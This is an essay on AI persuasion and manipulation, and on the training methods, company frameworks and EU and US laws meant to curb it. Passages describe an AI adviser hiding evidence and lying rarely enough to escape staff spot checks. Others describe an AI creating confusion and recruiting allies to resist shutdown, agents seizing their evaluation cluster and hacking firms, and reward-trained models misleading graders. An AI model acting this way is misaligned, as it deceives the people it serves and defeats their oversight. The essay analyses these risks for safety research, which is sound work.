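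According to the essay, government adoption of AI is well under way, contrary to the objection that it will be too slow for this to happen. In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and many political staff already use assistants to summarise bills.

A politician has strong reasons to believe an AI that has usually been right, particularly if colleagues rely on it too and it presents its advice as good for his re-election. This weakens another objection, that people resist beliefs that don't suit them.

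The essay argues that if someone harmed by the lie spoke up, it would be one person's word against a mass of apparent evidence, and an AI that sorts the politician's messages might never show him the protest. Its example is tobacco executives, who kept maintaining that smoking was safe. The example is weak because the executives profited from the claim and may not have believed it, and the public eventually learned the truth.

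A rival AI could also expose the lie, if it could see the evidence and its own aims gave it a reason to. The essay leaves open whether the politician would then recognise the lie, side with the wrong AI, or dismiss the dispute as a routine mistake. Officials who became suspicious of all AI would work more slowly than others and might lose out to them.

A comment on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* compares such AIs to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate threats in their own field or have political biases. Politicians sometimes trust these advisers too much, but democracies have survived it. This is reassuring only if leaders hear from several advisers and judge for themselves how much to trust each one. Those conditions might not hold if the same AI advised a leader, summarised the leader's reading and did the same for most of the leader's colleagues.

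Another comment mentions a British police chief who had just resigned over an AI tool's false claim that an Israeli football team had previously visited Britain. Nobody had set out to deceive the police, so the case shows only that officials will act on an AI's claim without checking it. The error also came out, and the chief's resignation should make other officials more careful.

Another objection is that the AI in this scenario succeeds because it is competent and controls what the politician sees. It would need hardly any skill at changing minds, so the scenario is not really about persuasion. This seems right, and it affects which evidence is relevant. A contest with champion debaters measures how well a system argues with strangers, not how readily an official would accept the hundredth recommendation from a system that was right the first 99 times. The failure of AI campaign adverts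 is not relevant either, because an adviser already has the official's attention. The evolutionary argument also loses much of its force, because one way people protect themselves from being fooled is to rely on those who have proved reliable, as this AI has.

It also matters less here that effects fade, because an adviser does not have to change someone's mind permanently if that person comes back the next morning. Deferring to a competent adviser is often sensible and can result from rational persuasion. Deference leads to manipulation when the system uses the trust it has earned to hide evidence.

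### Recruiting allies and causing confusion

Influence might also help an AI trying to stay in operation. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, discussed this in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports his view that an AI working against a company or government could recruit human allies and "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government tried to shut it down, it could create confusion about what was happening. Ordinary people might not be able to tell whether AI had caused the crisis or a government or company was abusing AI.

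This would take much less persuasive power than converting the public. People would only have to hesitate, or disagree for long enough to delay a decision. Rival persuaders would not protect people, because contradictory accounts would add to the confusion. The system might also find allies easily, since some people would lose money if it were shut down and others might be attached to it as a companion.

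Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge on Earth and people would be powerless to stop them. He thinks the chance would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast as they could, and he stresses that any number is a subjective opinion. His estimate covers hacking, drones, robots and new weapons as well as politics and persuasion, so it does not show how persuasive he expects AI to become.

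He also draws on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. He thinks it unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would. But the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, so the incident is evidence about hacking and has little bearing on an AI's ability to manipulate people.

Tadepalli treats persuasion as a rare chance to find out whether AI's skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to tasks without them. If AI's success in persuasion experiments does not carry over to elections, its progress on other tasks that are hard to grade may also be less than it seems. By contrast, Patel's (2026) introduction to a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing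 with. If so, the difficulty of rewarding AI for lasting changes of belief would not do much to limit its influence.

### Facts that would settle the dispute

How far AI influence could go depends heavily on how many independent assistants people use. If most officials rely on one model, its mistakes and biases push them all in the same direction, and a colleague's second opinion may come from the same model. Products with different names can also run on the same model, so the number of brands doesn't show how many independent assistants there are. Influence also depends on which systems people come to trust first. Someone who already relies on an honest assistant can use it to spot manipulation, while someone who relies on a dishonest one may trust its advice on whether to switch.

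Private conversations carry more risk than public messages. Opponents and journalists can respond to an advert, but usually only the user sees what a chatbot has told them. But making messages public doesn't protect people by itself, as the Zurich accounts on r/ChangeMyView showed.

Fairly good evidence now suggests that AI persuasion has small or short-lived effects on ordinary voters outside the laboratory. There is far less evidence on people who make important decisions. A useful test would be to give officials a long run of sound AI advice followed by one false recommendation, and record how many accept it.

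The trusted-adviser argument depends above all on whether people can check what they are told. Random checks would soon expose a system that lied often, but not one that lied rarely. If two of the 1,000 recommendations an official receives in a year are lies and staff check 200 at random, there is a 64% chance that they check neither. A system that could predict which recommendations the staff would check could lie in the others all year and still pass every check.

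Some claims may soon be too difficult for staff to check. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's prediction that people will find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to review one another. The reviewing system would need to be honest and different enough from the system it reviews not to share its faults.

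## How can developers keep a system from learning to manipulate?

Spot checks on a system's advice catch more when the system has little incentive to mislead people. Developers influence that incentive when they choose what to reward, write the rules the system learns to follow, and test it before release.

### Leaving people's reactions out of the reward

The simplest safeguard is to reward a system only for things it can't improve by influencing people, as when the bank rewards its assistant only for quoting correct prices. But no automatic test can measure whether advice about a marriage was good, so for many conversations developers need a person's opinion, or a reward model that predicts one. Paid graders have less at stake than users, but the models that Wen and colleagues trained learned to mislead graders too. Even if a company ignores ratings in training, it can bring back the incentive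 to manipulate by releasing whichever version keeps the most users.

Another approach keeps the feedback but penalises bad behaviour. xAI used it for Grok 4.20, according to the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report for the model. A language model judged how serious any undesirable behaviour was, and xAI lowered the reward accordingly. xAI applied these penalties both in situations built to provoke the behaviour and across its ordinary training tasks.

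Grok 4.20 was less likely than its predecessors to endorse plain falsehoods, but it adapted to users' opinions about as much as Grok 4 did. In simulated conversations, it validated a user's delusions 2% of the time, compared with 4% for Grok 4 and 8% for Grok 4.1. It was also less likely to change its answer when a user hinted at a wrong one. In a subtler test, xAI asked the same question twice with opposite opinions attached, such as that aliens are or are not real. The replies differed substantially in 35% of pairs, compared with 36% for Grok 4.

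A judge can penalise only the tactics it recognises, and the model may switch to ones it doesn't, as the ticket-booking assistant did when a filter stopped it from lying. Where a question has a checkable answer, developers could also subtract reward whenever a wrong answer wins a grader's approval. This would not help with politics, ethics or personal advice, where persuasive errors are hardest to detect.

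### Asking for ratings after people have seen the consequences

Someone who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation is partly rating a prediction. The borrower is satisfied because she expects the loan to work out, and the assistant has just shaped that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed collecting the rating after the outcome is known. The difference between the two ratings is:

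immediate rating: E[ U | b ]

hindsight rating: E[ U | w ]

U is how well things turn out for the user, b is what she believes after the conversation, and w is the state of the world. The assistant can change b by talking to her, but it can't make a product better by describing it more favourably.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones to collect training data would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate the user's decision and its outcome. The simulator predicts the outcome without seeing what the chatbot claimed. It may make mistakes, but the chatbot cannot cause them and so gains nothing by exaggerating.

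One experiment compared immediate and hindsight ratings for training shopping assistants built on small Llama models. A simulated customer needed a feature such as an 8K television screen and could learn about the three products only from the assistant. After training on immediate ratings, the assistant falsely said that two of the televisions had 8K screens. Customers' satisfaction rose during this training, but their real benefit fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none of the three had the feature.

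The researchers then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. They scored the benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

| Result for real shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
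| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings straight after the conversation were nearly identical, so a company that looked only at those would have seen no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

Feedback given in hindsight corrects only the errors that consequences reveal. Buyers in the experiment learned whether their purchase had the feature they needed. The borrower will find out whether she can afford the payments, but she may never learn that the credit union would have saved her £1,080. A developer would have to show her the alternatives as well as the outcome. Hindsight also fails if the system has changed what the person wants. Alice, whose assistant reassured her until she stopped caring about her diet, would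 still give it a good rating a year later.

People's later behaviour is a poor substitute for their later judgement of an interaction. Gausen describes a month-long trial by the UK AI Security Institute in which 3,500 people talked to chatbots that sought a personal relationship to different degrees. People came to want the chatbots' company more but enjoy it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood at the time but brought no lasting benefit. A company that counted return visits as a long-term success would have rewarded the chatbots for this outcome.

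### Penalising changes in what people want

Developers can instead try to measure how much a system changes people and penalize it for the change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this for recommenders before real users interact with them.

They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can predict how the users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then compare these preferences with ones they consider safe. One safe reference is the preferences the person started with. The other is the preferences she would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which stands in for how her tastes would have changed without the system's influence. The recommender's reward at each step becomes:

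value now + ν₁ × value to the person at the start + ν₂ × value to the person after random recommendations

All three terms measure the value of the same item, and ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two reference terms count. For example, Bob disliked conspiracy videos until a recommender led him to like them. Each video is now worth +100 under his current preferences, but −100 under his original preferences and, presumably, −100 under the preferences he would have had after seeing random videos. With equal weights, the total is −100 per video, so leaving him alone, which scores 0, becomes the better policy.

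Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to see. The researchers scored the chosen items against both the users' actual preferences at the time and the two safe references.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for the current step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
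| Rewarded over many steps | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Rewarded over many steps, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender scored highest on users' current preferences but lowest on the preferences they would otherwise have had. The penalty largely corrected this but reduced engagement, which many platforms earn money from, by about 30%.

These results used the simulation's true model of how users change, which a company would not have. When the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of users instead, the penalty still worked. But the learned model underestimated the harm, scoring the unpenalised recommender at 1.28 and 2.05 on the two safe references when the true values were −0.08 and −1.09. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, so a company could use it to choose between two of them, but could not rely on it to tell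 whether either was harmless. Real users may also change in ways that no simulation includes.

### Removing the credit for changing people

A penalty pushes a system to keep people as they were. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt wanted a system that doesn't try to change people in either direction. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, they call a person's preferences or political beliefs a "delicate" state, meaning that designers can't easily specify which values are good and that deliberate influence could easily do harm. Ordinary training and their alternative reward an action a as follows:

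ordinary reward: U(a, z(a))

path-specific reward: U(a, z(ā))

Here z(a) is the delicate state that results from the action a, and z(ā) is the state that would have resulted from a default action ā. Suppose frightening the borrower raises her chance of signing from 30% to 60%. Ordinary training credits the assistant with 60%. A path-specific objective credits it with the chance that she would sign after the same reply if her fear had stayed at its default level. If the reply affects her decision only through fear, that chance is 30%, and the assistant gains nothing by frightening her.

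In the simplest test of the path-specific objective, a robot has to fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the robot can push him into the river. An ordinary system pushes him. A system with the path-specific objective takes the long way, because its reward is calculated as if he were still standing there. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. An assistant could likewise respond to a fear the borrower already had, but gain nothing by creating one.

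Farquhar and colleagues also applied the method to Krueger's simulated news recommender. It slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. It did not stop the drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their interests. The method protects people only if they are fairly robust to unintended influence.

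It is also hard to compute outside a simulation. Nobody can observe the same borrower both frightened and left calm. Over more than one step, even a perfect experiment generally cannot determine the quantity the objective depends on, so developers have to rely on a model of the person and assume it is right.

### Choosing the baseline

Both methods need a baseline, an assumption about how the person would have changed without the system's influence, and that baseline decides which influence counts as legitimate. Suppose a good tutor teaches a pupil who dislikes algebra to enjoy it. If the baseline is her starting preferences, the tutor looks like the recommender that converted Bob. The measured change in preferences could be identical in both cases, even though only the pupil was educated.

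Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty would also discourage some harmless changes. Their ideal baseline is the preferences a person would develop with access to all the available content and the ability to take it in. In practice, they use random recommendations instead. That makes some sense for a video feed, but a random reply to a question about a loan would be meaningless.

Farquhar and colleagues prefer a baseline that simulates what would have happened under a default policy that people trust. For the bank, this could be a plain comparison of the available loans. The assistant would not be rewarded for signatures that depended on the borrower being more frightened, or less well informed, than the comparison would have left her. But it would also not be rewarded for explaining the loans better than the comparison did. Someone also has to choose the default, and while few people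 would object to a price list, there is no agreed neutral account of abortion or immigration.

Developers could avoid part of the problem by treating only some states of mind as delicate. For example, they could reward an assistant for correcting a borrower's beliefs about prices, but not for changing her mood. Beliefs and mood are hard to separate, though, because learning that she may lose her job both informs her decision and frightens her. Developers could also ignore the borrower's final state and judge only the reply, rewarding accurate comparisons and relevant reasons whatever she decides. This approach, which is close to the idea of process harm, avoids having to predict how her life would otherwise have gone, but developers would have to specify which methods are acceptable.

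### Written rules

AI companies now publish descriptions of acceptable influence and use them in training. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest when this is accurate and relevant, but it must not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution also includes the test that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

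The test works well on the loan example. The assistant could tell the borrower that it mentioned her job because she needs the car to get to work, but it could not comfortably tell her that it keeps mentioning her job because frightened customers sign. The test doesn't depend on a baseline, and it catches true statements chosen to mislead. But it misses open manipulation, such as emotional blackmail, and it relies on the model to recognise what it is doing. The simulated prosecutor came to label its own inventions as true, and the chatbot that encouraged drug use reasoned that this was good for the user. In both cases, the reward had distorted the judgement that a disclosure test would need.

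OpenAI's Model Spec, its equivalent of Anthropic's constitution, puts more weight on whose aim the influence serves. In the 2025 editions, the assistant must not steer users to pursue its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. Leaving the credit union off the list would clearly count as one of these methods, but the aim would be the bank's, so the protection also depends on what business customers may instruct a model to do. Anthropic's constitution lets businesses limit what Claude discusses but forbids them to make it manipulate users against their own interests, for example with false urgency.

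Both companies allow their models to write persuasive text on request. In politics, OpenAI permits general persuasion but not manipulation tailored to particular individuals or groups. The British experiments with nearly 77,000 participants suggest that this rule does little to reduce the models' persuasive effect, since personal information made them only slightly more persuasive. The rule makes more sense as protection against exploiting someone's particular weaknesses than as a limit on how far models can shift opinion.

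A model also has to keep following its rules when instructions contradict them. xAI trained Grok 4.20 on examples of reasoning through its refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests. The model refused almost every harmful request in ordinary chat, but it complied with 30% of a set of malicious multi-step tasks, such as fraud and harassment. When the standing instructions encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of test scenarios, twice the rate of Grok 4. xAI attributes this to the newer model following such instructions more closely. Training that helps a model serve honest businesses can therefore also make it more useful for manipulation.

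### Testing a model before release

Gausen lists five ways to test for influence, from cheapest to most expensive. Testers can check whether a model refuses to influence people in unacceptable ways, let it talk to simulated users, ask experts to provoke it, study records of real use, or run randomised trials with people.

Several tests measure whether models refuse persuasion tasks. PersuSafety, which Akbulut and colleagues include in their review, checks whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks and whether outside pressure weakens their resistance. The Attempt to Persuade Eval, a 2025 benchmark, measures how often a model tries to persuade a simulated person, whether or not it succeeds. Its topics range from ordinary controversies to joining a terrorist group. Many leading models were often willing to argue for harmful positions, and prompts designed to defeat their safeguards made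 them more willing. In the later conspiracy experiments, only one of four leading models mostly declined to argue for the conspiracies.

Refusing manipulative requests helps against a propagandist who asks openly, but it offers little protection when the request looks innocent, as when a shop tells its assistant to recommend a particular book.

xAI's only test of manipulative ability in its report on Grok 4.20 was MakeMeSay, a word game that OpenAI devised. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret word, and loses if it says the word itself or the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small, older Grok model. xAI calls the game particularly simple and concludes from the poor score that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. But Grok 4 won only 13% of its games, and it raised real people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 21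 points in a single conversation. Whatever the game measures, a low score is no evidence that a model can't change people's minds.

The human studies by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind are a much better test. The nine studies covered public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. The researchers asked participants for their opinions and also tested whether they would act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus to buy a trial of a food supplement. The organisations and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

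Gemini 3 Pro had the most influence on financial decisions and the least on health. In the health studies, the version with only a covert goal was less likely than the printed cards to strengthen people's existing preference. The model's built-in caution about health may have made it dull, since participants found it more repetitive and less helpful there. The cards were also harder to beat on health because they were more effective there than on the other subjects. Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests a model only on British political opinions therefore learns little about how it would influence an Indian investor.

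Counting manipulative phrases does not solve the problem either. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Still, a developer who trained a model to avoid the most frequent cues, which included fear and guilt, might remove the least effective ones.

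### Thresholds for release

A test is more useful if a company has decided in advance what it will do about a bad result. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company calls this threshold exploratory because the research is new.

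A lower alert threshold is meant to give warning before a model reaches the main threshold. If a model reaches the main threshold, Google DeepMind may release it only after an internal body has reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind also recommends protecting the model from theft, but less strictly than a model that could automate AI research, because harm from manipulation builds up more slowly and society can defend itself.

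Gemini 3 Pro did not come near the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in Britain. The model influenced participants more than printed cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not the testers encouraged them. The company saw no sign that the extra cues made the model more effective and said it would look into further safeguards.

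The company itself decides whether a model has crossed the line. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the framework's 2026 version, criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. The framework also lets the company consider whether rival models are as capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case releasing its own adds less risk. That is reasonable for any single release, but if every company reasoned this way, standards could fall across the industry.

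The threshold covers misuse, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others. It does not directly address a model that has learned to manipulate because its developer rewarded it for ratings or attention, and the study would be poorly suited to finding one. If such a model had learned to target 2% of users and moved their opinions by 50 points, it would find about eight of them among the 421 people who talked to the chatbot, and the average shift would be 1 point. With individual opinions varying by 25 points, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2 points between the chatbot group and the 189 people who read cards.

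OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles the most severe risks, originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI that acts autonomously. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The revised version tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing technology, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not qualify. It said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

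Critics of this decision, including the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, thought it was a mistake while models were becoming more persuasive. Evidence that most changes of opinion fade gives OpenAI's reasoning some support, and Google DeepMind also treats manipulation as a slower harm. But a slow harm is easier to reverse only if someone is measuring it. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025, a month before it dropped the category, was much more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and outside researchers, not OpenAI, published the measurement.

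## What can law, disclosure and people's own defences do?

A company can change its own rules at any time, as OpenAI did when it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. A law binds even companies that would rather not act, but someone has to prove a violation. That is difficult when the people affected may not know they were manipulated.

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act, the first broad law on AI, bans a short list of practices outright. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A system breaks the ban only if it meets all of these conditions, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain. The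 guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, for example through images that flash past too quickly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. Despite the word "purposefully", the European Commission says that no human needs to have intended the manipulation. It gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they exploit the human feedback in its training, as Williams and Carroll's models did. According to Recital 29 of the Act, the ban also covers influence that people notice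 but cannot resist, so it could apply to emotional blackmail.

The ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions. The guidelines give no method for telling incidental manipulation from learned manipulation. A regulator could use the behavioural test of intent, which checks whether the system switches to another tactic when the first stops working.

Material distortion means that the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A regulator only has to show that this is likely, not that it has already happened. Regulators usually consider the effect on the average person in the group that the system targets, but the European Commission allows them to consider specific individuals when the manipulation is personalised. This matters for a system that manipulates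 only 2% of its users, because the average user would notice nothing wrong. True statements can count too. The Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way.

The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must still be significant. If a shopping assistant cost a million customers €20 each, they would lose €20 million in total, but probably none of them would have suffered enough for the ban to apply.

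For example, the ban would cover a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The European Commission considers such a chatbot illegal if some users could be expected to follow its advice and have a heart attack, unless its maker had taken proper precautions. This applies even if the maker wanted to improve people's health.

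The bookshop chatbot that Salvi and colleagues told to hide its intent would probably escape the ban. It led people to choose sponsored books at twice the rate expected by chance, which is good evidence of distortion. But the ban also requires significant harm, and a reader who ends up with a decent novel has not been significantly harmed. EU consumer law has no such threshold, so it would be a better basis for a case.

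The loan example is harder to judge. If the bank operated in the EU, a regulator would have to argue that overpaying by £1,080 is significant harm, which it may be for someone afraid of losing her job. A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. It may cover people who are temporarily unemployed or deeply in debt, but not people who are simply lonely. The manipulation ban might still protect lonely people.

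Cohen (2023) criticised an early draft of the EU AI Act as poorly designed to deal with the threat from manipulative AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's legal analysis, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, later amendments extended the ban on subliminal techniques to cover manipulative and deceptive ones, and to include systems that distort behaviour even if that is not their objective. The analysis still finds the threshold for the ban high and parts of the test very subjective.

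The Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. A company can therefore train a model in its laboratory by rewarding it for changing people's minds. The ban applies only once the company releases the model or tests it on the public in real conditions.

### The European code for the most capable models

The Act also requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how they can do this. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

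The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. This definition fits the trusted-adviser scenario better than Article 5(1)(a) does, because it doesn't require proof that the official was harmed. It less obviously covers a chatbot that exploits a vulnerable 2% of its users, although 2% of a billion users is 20 million people.

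Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. X, which belongs to the same group as xAI, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying legal duties still apply to Meta. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess a risk that it had dropped from its own framework three months before the code appeared. The code also calls for evaluations that reflect how a model behaves outside the test, so a company would find it hard to defend using a word game like MakeMeSay.

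### What Europe is enforcing

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate the makers of general-purpose models, order changes and impose fines. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that enforcement of the bans began on the same date. The maximum fine for breaking a ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

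The European Commission's AI Office handles AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and AI within the largest online platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. National authorities handle most others, including a bank's assistant that runs on another company's model.

The enforcement steps reported so far have not been about influence on users. The AI Office's first formal requests for information, in late August, covered security, outside evaluations, monitoring and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The answers on evaluations may include tests for manipulation. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms.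 In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents.

Members of the public can report suspected violations of the EU AI Act, but they must identify themselves and describe what happened (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). People who never noticed the manipulation cannot describe it. A separate, anonymous channel for insiders may be more useful, because a company's engineers know what they reward a model for.

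### American laws and lawsuits

The United States has no equivalent ban, so officials rely on general consumer protection law and a few state laws about chatbots. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users in some circumstances that they are talking to software. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours, while California requires one for minors, which must also suggest a break.

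To win a case under these rules, someone has to prove only that the plan or the notice was missing, not that the chatbot manipulated anyone. But a companion app could send every reminder on time and still make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. An early version of California's bill would have restricted reward tactics that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decision. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A bank's AI assistant would be deceptive if it falsely told a borrower that no other lender would accept her. If it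 only kept bringing up her employer's warning, and she could easily have compared lenders herself, the case against the bank would be much weaker.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC used a power that lets it gather information but not punish companies, and the order is not a finding that any of them broke the law.

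State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have gone further. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Florida had already sued the company separately.

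TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that the eight states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence and reinforce delusions. Idaho's attorney general says OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "overly agreeable" and to feign compassion, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*. The states also complain of dangerous medical advice and AI agents that hacked into companies. They want financial penalties and changes to ChatGPT.

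The suits are at an early stage and the allegations are unproven. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that the allegations may all predate August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It would be very difficult to prove from the existing medical evidence that ChatGPT caused a particular person's delusions. The states may find it easier to show that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, since that depends on what the company said and knew.

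### Disclosing the speaker, the sponsor and the aim

Since August 2026 the AI Act has also required chatbots to make clear that they are AI. This disclosure seems to do almost nothing to reduce persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read messages about public policy that were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. The messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023) found that people rated messages slightly lower when they knew that an AI had written them, but a lower rating does not mean that a message persuades less.

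*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested disclosure in live conversations with 1,500 British adults, using 60 policies that chatbots had already promoted effectively. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and to hide that goal. All participants read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. The researchers varied only what else they disclosed.

| Disclosure | Shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
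|---|---|
| Nothing further | 12.6 |
| A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew that they were talking to an AI. The fuller disclosure told people which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had been instructed to hide its goal. People who saw it argued against the chatbot more in their own minds and found the conversation more manipulative, but were not significantly angrier. They also talked for slightly longer than the group that saw neither message, so leaving early does not explain why the chatbot's effect on them was smaller.

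Half the effect still remained. This is consistent with the election experiments, in which people knew the AI would try to persuade them but moved towards the other candidate anyway.

EU rules on political advertising require adverts to identify their sponsor and explain how they target people, but the rules do not cover chatbots. Participants in the British experiment knew that some campaign was behind the chatbot, and it still moved them by about 13 points. A vague mention of a sponsor therefore gives little protection, but the experiment did not test whether naming a sponsor that participants distrusted would help. In the bookshop experiment, "Sponsored" labels and a warning reduced how often people chose sponsored items, but the reduction could be due to chance.

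Disclosing the aim depends on the company telling the truth, and people may stop paying attention after seeing the notice many times. It would also miss influence that a system learned from its reward. For example, the bank could publish its assistant's instructions, and they might say only that it should be helpful. A more useful notice would tell customers that the bank had trained the assistant to increase the number of signed loans, but none of these experiments tested that kind of notice.

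### What people can do for themselves

General warnings give people little protection. People who used biased writing assistants changed their views about as much whether or not the researchers had warned them of possible bias. The British experiment suggests that a warning needs to describe the particular aim of the manipulation, so that people know which claims to doubt.

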